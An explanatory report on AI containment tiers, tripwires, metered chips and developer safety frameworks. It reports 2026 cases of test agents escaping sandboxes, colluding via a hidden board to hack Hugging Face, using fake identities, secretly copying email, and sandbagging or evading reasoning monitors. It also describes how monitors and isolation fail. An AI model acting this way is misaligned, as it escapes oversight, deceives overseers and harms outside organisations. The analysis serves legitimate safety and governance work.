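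These problems are a reason to divide the work. Developers can run most of the tests, since they know their systems best, while outside evaluators repeat a sample and look for dangers the developer missed. How much risk the public should bear is a political decision, which Caputo and colleagues would leave to governments and public debate. Governments can also better supply some of the evidence, because an estimate of misuse depends on how skilled criminals and terrorists are, and intelligence agencies know more about that than any AI company does.

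## What isolation would each class need, and has isolation held?

A danger class is useful only if an operator can use it to decide which barriers to put around a system. Isolation can be as light as keeping a program out of certain files, or as strict as housing it in a separate building where staff can cut the power. Stricter isolation closes more routes to the outside world, including some the system needs for its work.

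### From restricted permissions to a physical switch

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its invoices. From lightest to strictest, the company could use:

- **Restricted permissions**, which limit the files, accounts and tools that the agent may use. It might draft payments that only a manager can release. This catches ordinary mistakes cheaply, but the manager has to approve every payment.
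- **A sandbox**, which keeps a faulty or hostile program away from the rest of the computer. The agent runs a little slower and loses direct access to things outside, such as a shared calendar. The protection lasts only until someone, or something, finds a flaw in the sandbox software.
- **Filtered network access**, which lets the agent contact only approved addresses, such as the bank and the tax office. Work stops when a new supplier is not on the list. Each approved service also becomes part of the barrier, because a flaw in it could open a way to everything else.
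- **No network**, also called an air gap. The agent can't attack a distant computer directly, but it can't look anything up either, and an employee has to carry invoices in and payment files out.
- **Dedicated hardware with a physical shut-off**, which puts the agent on chips that no other program shares and lets staff cut its cables or power. This still works if the agent has taken over the software that should stop it. The company would need special machines and trained staff, an absurd expense for paying invoices.

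Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, group containment measures by how much inconvenience researchers will accept. Light containment is simple and convenient, and includes sandboxes and firewalls. Medium containment may raise costs, but by less than tenfold. It includes specialised hardware, outside supervisors who practise with drills, and erasing between runs whatever the AI has learned about its researchers.

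Heavy containment is for an AI more intelligent than people, and researchers should have strong theoretical reasons to think that nothing can get around it. One example is limiting the AI to a few yes/no answers. Ten such answers can form only 1,024 (2¹⁰) different messages, which leaves the AI little room to manipulate whoever reads them. This limit also restricts how much useful work the AI can do, and Babcock and colleagues expect that a developer using heavy containment in a competitive field would fall behind.

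Inconvenience can also weaken security directly, because researchers may disable part of a barrier that gets in the way of their work. A slightly weaker barrier that staff leave in place can be safer than a strict one they keep switching off.

The guidelines also explain that an air gap is not enough, because it does not stop the AI inside from falsifying its test results, tampering with the programs that monitor it or altering the hardware it runs on. Babcock and colleagues also found that every major software sandboxing product they checked had contained a critical flaw within the previous two years.

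Babcock and colleagues propose nesting several different kinds of barriers and watching for attempts on the inner ones, which gives staff a chance to shut the system down before it escapes. They also recommend that only a few people deal with a highly capable AI, so that the developer can screen and train them. Even with these measures, they regard containment as a way to study an AI while making it safe, not as a permanent solution.

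### Guillotine, a strict modern design

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose Guillotine, a computer built to hold a hostile AI. On an ordinary server, the supervising software and the programs it supervises often share a processor, and traces of one can leak to the other. Guillotine runs the model on its own processor cores, which are not wired to the memory of the supervising cores. All the model's traffic with the outside passes through the supervising cores, which can also pause the model, inspect its memory or turn it off.

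The hardware also prevents the model from adding new executable code while it runs. This would stop a model from rewriting its own program, but it would do little to stop a model from designing a successor and sending the design to its developer, who may have asked for it.

The design has six levels of isolation, and operators can move a model between them as the danger changes:

1. Standard: the model can communicate freely, but only through the supervising cores.
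2. Probation: operators restrict its communication or record more of it.
3. Severed: the model loses all communication but stays on, so that operators can examine it.
4. Offline: operators turn everything off and disconnect the cables.
5. Decapitation: operators damage the cables, so somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: operators destroy the machines and the equipment around them, for instance by fire or flooding.

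Seven administrators control the level, and five must agree to relax it but only three to tighten it. A model that had manipulated four of them could neither loosen its restrictions nor stop the other three from tightening them. If the model had an independent 20% chance of persuading each administrator, its chance of persuading at least five would be about 0.5%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real protection would be weaker.

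Guillotine depends on detecting when the model misbehaves, and Mickens and colleagues mostly leave the choice of detector open. They also designed it for deployed models, so a developer would have to adapt it for training, when a model can already act through tools and nobody yet knows what it can do.

Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They want the law to require it for models that pose systemic risk, and to reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. If regulators used the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule would cover many ordinary chatbots. At the standard level, those chatbots could still serve the public, so the main burden would be replacing the hardware.

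### Keeping thieves out and keeping a system in

The best-known security scale for AI companies measures protection from theft. The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels for a model's weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, level 1 can resist amateurs, level 3 can resist cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders, and level 5 can resist a state that has made the company a priority target.

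The scale rests on a broad survey of possible attacks. The survey identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the testing company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Work on the top level is still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first version of detailed requirements, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

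A company with a high RAND level may be well protected against theft of its model weights but still be unable to contain its own AI. Unlike a thief, who has to get in, find the weights and take them out, an AI agent starts inside with tools and permissions from its operator. It can do harm by sending commands, without moving its weights.

A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a large model's weights for days, because the weights are so big. But even with a limit of 10 megabits a second, a 10-kilobyte message containing harmful code would leave in less than a hundredth of a second.

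Research methods are also hard to contain with such a limit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the know-how behind AI systems and notes that a brief conversation can give some of it away. An agent that does AI research would know many of these methods.

Protecting a model from theft can conflict with containing it. At RAND's levels 4 and 5, models run in "confidential computing" environments, which use special hardware to hide a computation from other software on the machine. This hinders a thief who has broken into the machine, but it can also block the view of supervisors, who need to see what an AI is doing to contain it. A developer would have to build the monitoring into the protected environment from the start.

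A dangerous system needs strong protection from theft, because a thief could run it without any of its barriers. Each danger class should therefore set separate requirements for keeping attackers out and for containing the system.

### The breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI systems under test at five organisations attacked or tried to deceive people and companies outside the tests. A barrier failed at OpenAI, but in most of the other cases there was no barrier between the system and the internet.

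The OpenAI case was the largest. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack.

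According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox, but the agents got past its restrictions by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers. The investigation that Greenblatt describes did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so the explanation of why they failed comes mainly from OpenAI.

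OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models attacked real systems in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, breaching three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left it open through a misunderstanding.

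Six runs are about one in 23,500, but this low rate is little comfort because Anthropic ran enough tests to breach three organisations. It was also slow to find out: the earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic discovered it only in July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both Meta's case and the Anthropic incidents to configuration errors. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular accidentally gave Meta's model access to the internet, and the model then exploited a security flaw. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes on his blog that Google has confirmed its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The fact that Irregular ran these tests doesn't prove that the same mistake was responsible.

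Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the agents in its tests internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and used fake identities to win approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

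Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) included such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is weak evidence about the two models, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. No agent escaped AISI's sandbox, but none tried to, so the incident reveals little about the sandbox's strength.

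### Capable systems or poor practice?

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and AISI are poor evidence that isolation fails against capable systems, because the systems there used a connection that somebody had left open.

Poor practice explains part of the OpenAI case too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, staff saw an agent with forbidden internet access. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing before it understood the wider problem. It also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests.

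In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout describes an old problem that now occurs faster and at greater scale. A company blocks one route with a firewall but overlooks another, and an intruder finds it. On this view, the remedy is ordinary security work. AISI's experience gives this some support, since it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. But AISI is still checking past tests for similar behaviour, so nobody can yet say whether those controls worked every time.

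The reply that poor practice was to blame is weaker for the sandbox itself. OpenAI had tested it, and following procedures carefully does not fix a flaw that nobody has discovered. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that sandboxing products contained many such flaws. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour was as much to blame as the security.

The two factors also compound each other, so precautions that were good enough for last year's model can be inadequate for this year's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of test environments have an overlooked route to the internet. A weak model that finds one such route in 100 will get out of 0.05% of environments. A strong model that finds 60 in 100 will get out of 3%, even though the developer has been no more careless. To bring the rate back to 0.05%, the developer would have to reduce the share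 of environments with an overlooked route from 5% to less than 0.1%.

Within a few months, several well-funded organisations made such mistakes, though all had reason to be careful. A scheme should therefore assume that some barriers will be badly configured. OpenAI now aims to design its networks so that breaking into one part is not enough to reach the internet. This is the layered approach that Babcock and colleagues recommended.

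There is also little evidence about how well the strictest forms of isolation, such as an air gap, would hold. Any system that broke into a distant company's computers must have had a network route to them, whether or not anyone intended it, so these cases test sandboxes and filtered connections. An air gap would at least have kept OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face directly.

An air gap would not necessarily have protected OpenAI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that the company had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. If those machines had been on the same side of the gap as the agents, the agents could still have attacked them. Operators therefore need barriers between the AI and other machines on its side of the gap, especially the machines that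 monitor it.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often isolation succeeds. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. That count mixes escapes with other misbehaviour, and companies don't publish comparable figures for runs in which a barrier stopped an attempt. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, which could at least establish how often a barrier failed and how often somebody had left it open.

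### An illustrative ladder

The scale below combines elements of the schemes described so far, none of which contains all five levels. The classes are illustrative. The scale applies to a model whose other safeguards are switched off, as they were in most of the tests that went wrong.

| Illustrative class | Isolation | Published source for the rung |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers questions and is poor at hacking | Restricted permissions | None for this pairing; common security practice |
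| 2. Uses tools but is poor at hacking | Sandbox and firewall | Light containment in Babcock and colleagues |
| 3. Can exploit known weaknesses and works unattended | Separate sandboxes; network access only to approved services | Partly AISI and OpenAI, which adopted similar controls after their incidents but without these classes |
| 4. Can find new flaws in well-defended systems | No network; monitoring on separate machines | *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* requires an air gap for its top rating; the separate monitoring is an addition |
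| 5. Could defeat the people and software supervising it | Dedicated hardware with a physical shut-off | Mickens and colleagues, for models that pose systemic risk |

The step from the third rung to the fourth matters most for current models. OpenAI's sandbox resembled the third rung, and it failed against agents that could find new flaws. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview did well enough in hacking tests to belong on the fourth rung when their safeguards are off.

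Cutting off internet access would make some tests less realistic. AISI gave its agents access because a human attacker would have it. Testers could copy the necessary tools into a closed network, but an agent might then fail only because nobody had supplied the right one, and its measured ability, and possibly its class, would be too low. AISI now wants its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, which is a reasonable compromise for a model on the third rung but risky for one on the fourth.

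The public version of a model can have looser isolation if its other safeguards work. OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But the same reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and one agent is enough to find a flaw and share it.

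Isolation is least useful for products whose purpose is communication. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so its operator can't disconnect it. In October 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked whether sandboxing could contain rogue agents. In a passage that Willison quotes, he warned that personal agents linked by email, chat and shared documents have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. Even if each agent were in its own sandbox, the worm would travel through the messages the agents are supposed to exchange.

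A smaller case followed in November, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times. If it had, a network filter might have missed the copies, since sending email can be a normal part of an agent's work. To stop them, the operator would need to check who receives each message or require approval before the agent sends email.

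## What can deliberate limits and automatic shutdown checks add?

An agent that handles email must communicate with the outside world, so its operator needs safeguards that still work when isolation is loose. The operator can weaken or slow the agent, which Bostrom called stunting. The operator can also add tripwires, automatic checks that halt the agent at a sign of danger.

### Stunting and its dilemma

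Stunting can include limits on self-improvement as well as on hardware, memory and information. Barrett and Baum count limits on self-improvement as a form of containment, because such limits could stop a system from starting to improve itself or stop the process of improvement in its successors before one becomes superintelligent. In their model, a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold at once, and one is that containment fails. A limit that held would therefore prevent the catastrophe even if the system had dangerous goals.

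Bostrom doubted that developers could find the right amount of stunting. In IEET's summary of his view, a system with too many limits is just another piece of "dumb" software, while one with too few can overcome them. Suppose a company wants an AI to find security flaws in a large program. If the AI can read only one file at a time, it will miss every flaw that involves two files. If it can read all the files and remember what it finds, it knows enough to plan an attack as well as a repair.

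Bostrom had a similar doubt about restricting information. Even if a system sees only facts about peptide chemistry, the data could imply much more than its owners realise. The experiments with filtered training data partly support him, since a model could infer some of what its developers had left out.

The dilemma would be easier to manage if developers could limit one ability at a time. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed hiding all program code from an AI, so that it would need weeks to learn hacking even if it escaped. The commenter thought such an AI would make an excellent service robot. It would be useless for reviewing software, though, and software work is one of the main uses of today's agents.

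### Which limits exist

Developers already use several mild forms of stunting. The stricter forms are still proposals.

| Limit | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Self-modification | Normal for leading commercial models |
| Filtered training data | Information | In use for some models |
| Caps on each customer's requests | Speed | In use, mainly to share out computing power |
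| Legal cap on inference rate | Speed | Proposed |
| Metered computation | Total computation | Proposed for AI; similar locks exist on phones and servers |

A developer freezes a model's weights by ending training before release, so customers use the same network that evaluators tested. This keeps the test results relevant, but it limits the system less than it seems to, because an agent can still write itself notes and tools. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 13* foresaw a more extreme version, in which an AI with no access to its own code builds a stronger AI in its memory.

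A speed limit gives people time to react. The number of actions an agent can take between an alarm and a halt is

*n* = *r* × *t*

where *r* is its actions per second and *t* is the time in seconds that it takes to stop it. If stopping it takes five minutes, an agent that takes ten actions a second can take 3,000 more. At one action every ten seconds, it can take only 30. The slow agent could still do a useful night's work, so a speed limit may cost less than a limit on knowledge. It suits urgent work badly, such as defending a network during an attack.

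Metered computation would build the limit into the hardware. Under Aguirre's proposal, a chip performs only as much training or inference as its licence allows, and then needs a new licence. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would issue the licences. Several bodies could also share the job, so that, say, three out of five would have to sign each licence. The governor could turn a model off by no longer issuing licences.

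This could work like a prepaid electricity meter inside the chip. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each authorised operation. The chip stops working when the allowance reaches zero. Designers could put separate meters on many basic functions, such as adding numbers or passing messages, so that someone who disabled one meter would still be limited by the others.

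*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a related design in which several countries would jointly set the rules that chips enforce. One possible rule would require an unexpired licence for large computations. The countries could update the rules, which would help when thresholds go out of date.

Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and he cites close precedents. Apple can remotely lock a stolen device, and IBM and Intel sell server capacity that customers unlock later. These examples show that remote locks can work commercially, but they are weaker evidence that a lock would withstand a government that owns the chips and wants to break it.

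Unlike an ordinary off switch, a licence that lapses still stops the system if someone cuts the control line. Once cut off from the governor, the system runs only until its allowance runs out. The drawback is that a fault at the governor could shut down every hospital and business that depends on the chips.

Longer licences would make such shutdowns rarer but leave a dangerous system running for longer. A cluster of 1,000 H100s performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so with an hourly licence it could perform up to 3.6 × 10²¹ operations after the governor decided to stop it. In theory, that is enough for DeepSeek-V3 to write about 49 billion tokens.

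Metering also offers no protection until somebody notices the danger. In the eight days between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's security alert, a governor with no information about the attack would have renewed an hourly licence about 190 times.

### What a tripwire watches

Tripwires are meant to notice the danger automatically. Bostrom described three kinds, according to IEET:

- Behavioural tripwires watch what the system does. Detectors around an isolated AI might look for any attempt to communicate by radio. For a modern agent, they might check its commands and network traffic.
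- Ability tripwires test what the system can do. They halt the project if the system shows a new ability, improves unusually fast or comes close to a set threshold.
- Content tripwires watch the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, for instance in how it represents its final goals.

LessWrong's *Tripwire* defines the term more narrowly, as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically. Both definitions exclude a monitor that only writes a report for staff.

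Some policy writers also use "tripwire" for a capability threshold, such as a rule that a developer must improve its security once a model can help someone make a weapon. People have to carry out such a rule, which may take months, while a tripwire in Bostrom's sense stops a running system automatically.

Operators have to decide in advance whether a tripwire will block a single command, pause one agent or stop every copy of the model, and who can restart the system. Bostrom expected developers to lose patience with tripwires that kept interrupting them, and a team that is behind schedule has a strong reason to call an alarm false. A restart should therefore require approval from someone outside the project who has seen an explanation of what set off the alarm. Such a rule might have kept OpenAI from resuming its tests too soon after the outage of July 2026.

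An AI can be made to halt even when there is no sign of trouble. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* suggested programming an AI to stop and wait for instructions as soon as it is 99.95% sure that it has improved its objective by at least 1%. People could then check the direction of the changes before they became large. Doubling the objective in 1% steps would take 70 steps, with a stop after each, so this method suits a few important projects much better than everyday work.

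### How many alarms are real?

An automatic shutdown has to cope with false alarms, which can outnumber real ones even when the monitor is very accurate. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are truly dangerous. A monitor detects 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

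Only about 1% of the alarms are real, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. If every alarm shut down the whole service, the service would stop about once every 86 seconds. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm instead, the company would need about 84 hours of review a day, or more than ten full-time staff. The monitor would still miss one dangerous action every ten days.

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on its cost. An operator should halt when

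*q* × *H* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm that a halt would prevent and *c* is what the halt costs. With *q* at about 1%, the harm has to be about 100 times the cost. Pausing one agent might waste $10 of work, so it makes sense whenever the possible harm is above roughly $1,000. Stopping a whole service at a cost of $1 million makes sense only if the possible harm is above roughly $100 million. A single alarm from this monitor should therefore pause one agent automatically, and the operator should require stronger evidence before stopping everything.

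A second check can supply that evidence. Suppose it examines only the flagged actions, confirms 95% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. Another option is a decoy, such as a file of fake passwords that no legitimate task requires. Suppose a fifth of the dangerous actions touch the decoy, while one harmless action in ten million does.

| Daily results | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous actions missed |
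|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Monitor and second check | 9.4 | 10 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Decoy alone | 2 | 0.1 | 95% | 8 |

Adding the second check removes most false alarms, but the two together miss six times as many dangerous actions as the monitor alone. The result would be worse if both checks had the same weaknesses, as with two similar sandboxes. The decoy misses most dangerous actions, but its alarms are credible enough to justify a wide shutdown. An operator could use all three, with the monitor pausing single agents and the decoy stopping every copy.

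The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the system acts dangerously. If 1,000 of the million daily actions were dangerous, about half of the first monitor's alarms would be real. An alarm from a system with a record of attacking things outside its task therefore deserves a stronger response than the same alarm from a system with no such record.

### Can a monitor trust written reasoning?

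Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can check these steps for signs of a harmful plan. Such monitoring is the closest thing in regular use to a content tripwire, although the written steps may leave out some of the computation behind the answer.

OpenAI ran 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring its outputs alone. In separate research, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which would make it hard for them to keep a plan out of the text. There were already doubts about how long such monitoring would keep working. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper in which they described the method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able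 to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Findings on GPT-6 Astra support those doubts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The trade news site Forkast puts the rate of control at 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. Astra's system card calls the result a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

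OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. With that instruction, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

These results mainly show what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. It also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A model has more trouble carrying out a long plan if it can't write any of it down, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Monitors that read reasoning may therefore remain useful against complicated attacks but miss simple harmful acts, such as deleting a file.

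In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. This could mean that Astra behaved better or that the monitors missed more. Better behaviour seems more likely, since the evasion results came mostly from tests that asked for evasion, but the number of flags can't rule out that the monitors missed more.

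The invented company would have the same difficulty. If its monitor's detection rate fell from 99% to 60%, it would miss four dangerous actions a day instead of one every ten days. But daily alarms would fall only from about 1,010 to 1,006, which nobody would notice. Operators can detect such a decline only by regularly planting dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

Inside the company, OpenAI now monitors the whole sequence of steps an agent takes, as well as its chain of thought. It has added similar monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. A sequence can reveal a danger that no single step does. For example, an agent may have good reason to open a customer list and good reason to send an email, but the two together could be a leak.

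OpenAI regards this monitoring as an extra safeguard and relies mainly on training the model to behave well. To judge whether the monitoring is strong enough for a danger class, a regulator would need to know its detection rate, false-alarm rate and how long it takes to stop an agent.

### Matching limits and checks to the class

The table adds limits and tripwires to the illustrative isolation ladder. Each class keeps the safeguards of the classes listed above it. The pairings are suggestions, and no published scheme has adopted them.

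| Illustrative class | Added limits | Added checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers questions and is poor at hacking | Frozen weights | Logs that staff can review later |
| 2. Uses tools but is poor at hacking | Caps on spending and on actions per task | Automatic blocking of single commands |
| 3. Can exploit known weaknesses and works unattended | A pace slow enough for people to intervene | Automatic pause of the agent; someone outside the project approves a restart |
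| 4. Can find new flaws in well-defended systems | Few copies; permission to run that lapses within hours | Decoys that halt every copy; several people must approve a restart |
| 5. Could defeat the people and software supervising it | Metered chips, if any exist by then | Shut-off hardware that does not rely on the software monitor |

Bostrom's dilemma becomes harder in the higher classes, because developers build those systems for the same abilities that make them dangerous. The added limits in those classes therefore restrict a system's speed, number of copies and running time more than its knowledge. A company could still use a class 4 system to search for flaws in the company's own software, but more slowly and under closer watch.

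Developers should test a tripwire before any system reaches the class that depends on it. If they first test it on a system that can defeat it, a failed test may be a real escape. A less capable model can safely stand in for the dangerous one, particularly if the testers tell it to evade the check, as OpenAI did with Astra. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 99% of a given kind of action, testers would have to plant about 300 examples and see the monitor catch every one.

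The tests also have to start early. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer who needs five months to build and test a monitor has to begin when models can handle tasks about half as long as those that define the next class. Passing the test with a weaker model is only partial evidence that the monitor will work on a stronger one, so the developer should repeat the test at each new checkpoint while the system is still in strict isolation.

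### A system that waits

A capable system might behave well while the tripwire could catch it, and act only once it could evade it. A long period without alarms would then be weak evidence of safety. Suppose assessors think there is a 90% chance that a system is safe, an 8% chance that it is openly dangerous and a 2% chance that it is dangerous but patient. After enough time without an alarm, they can rule out open danger, and their confidence that the system is safe rises to 0.90 / 0.92, or about 97.8%. Further monitoring can't raise it while no alarm sounds, because a patient system would have behaved exactly like a safe one so far.

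*Superintelligence 13* gives Bostrom's partial answer, which is to test the system without its knowledge and use decoys to tempt it into revealing itself early. These methods work less well as models get better at recognising tests. Ability tripwires have a similar weakness, since Astra could hide its abilities when OpenAI told it to.

The objection has less force against a check that doesn't depend on the system's honesty. An alarm on outgoing connections works equally well against patient and impulsive systems, as long as they can't disable it or find another route out. How long that remains true depends on the system's ability, which assessors can study directly by having a copy of the system try to defeat the alarm in a closed laboratory. If the copy succeeds, the alarm is too weak, but a failure is less informative because the copy may have held back.

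Cutting the power could stop an AI system in one building, and *Superintelligence 13* quotes a reviewer of Bostrom's book, Brian Clegg, who suggests shutting down the power station if necessary. But a model may have thousands of copies in data centres across several countries, some of them running services that people urgently need. Researchers have also looked for ways to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. An indifferent system wouldn't resist, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working and might disable it by accident during a task.

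Metered chips would solve part of this problem, because a patient system would gain nothing by cutting its link to the governor. It could still try to persuade the people who renew its licence that nothing is wrong, and they would judge it partly by the same record of days without incident.

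## What happened when developers and governments put tiers into practice?

Since 2023, AI companies have had written rules for when a system is dangerous enough to need safeguards such as isolation, limits and tripwires, and governments have since added their own. None of these schemes follows the proposals closely. The companies set thresholds by type of harm, and the European Union mostly sorts AI by what people use it for.

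### Thresholds for each type of harm

OpenAI rates its models in three categories under its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. The framework also had Low and Medium levels until OpenAI removed them in April 2025 because it didn't use them in its work.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
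| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

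A model rated High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Separate ratings show which kind of safeguard a model needs.

A danger gets its own category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria.

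The requirement that a danger be measurable is more troubling, because a serious danger can go without a threshold if nobody can test for it well. OpenAI lists self-copying, resisting shutdown and undermining safeguards only as "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level. Still, if a model is already High in another category and can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would hold anyway.

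The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by how they are used. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, will carry duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and most other software has no new duties. One model can therefore fall into several groups, depending on how it is used. General-purpose models have too many uses to classify this way, so the Act has separate rules for them, with extra duties for the largest.

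### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels modelled on biosafety levels. Under the policy's if-then commitments, the company would add stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

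Anthropic first applied the level 3 protections in May 2025. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help making chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have, and that the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy.

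In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month. Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
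- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. RAND considers its top security level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

The first reason is a weak argument for dropping a pause. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic itself applied the level 3 safeguards while it was still unsure. The third reason is much stronger, because a promise to stop until the company achieves something impossible is a promise to stop indefinitely, and few people would expect a company to keep that promise.

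The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces two kinds of public document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Some of these reports need outside review. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals.

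One of these goals was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. To Anthropic's credit, the goal was specific enough for it to fail, but the company also judged its own result.

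Opinion on the rewrite is divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also warns that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own word and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relays harsher complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, while spending heavily on speeding up AI research.

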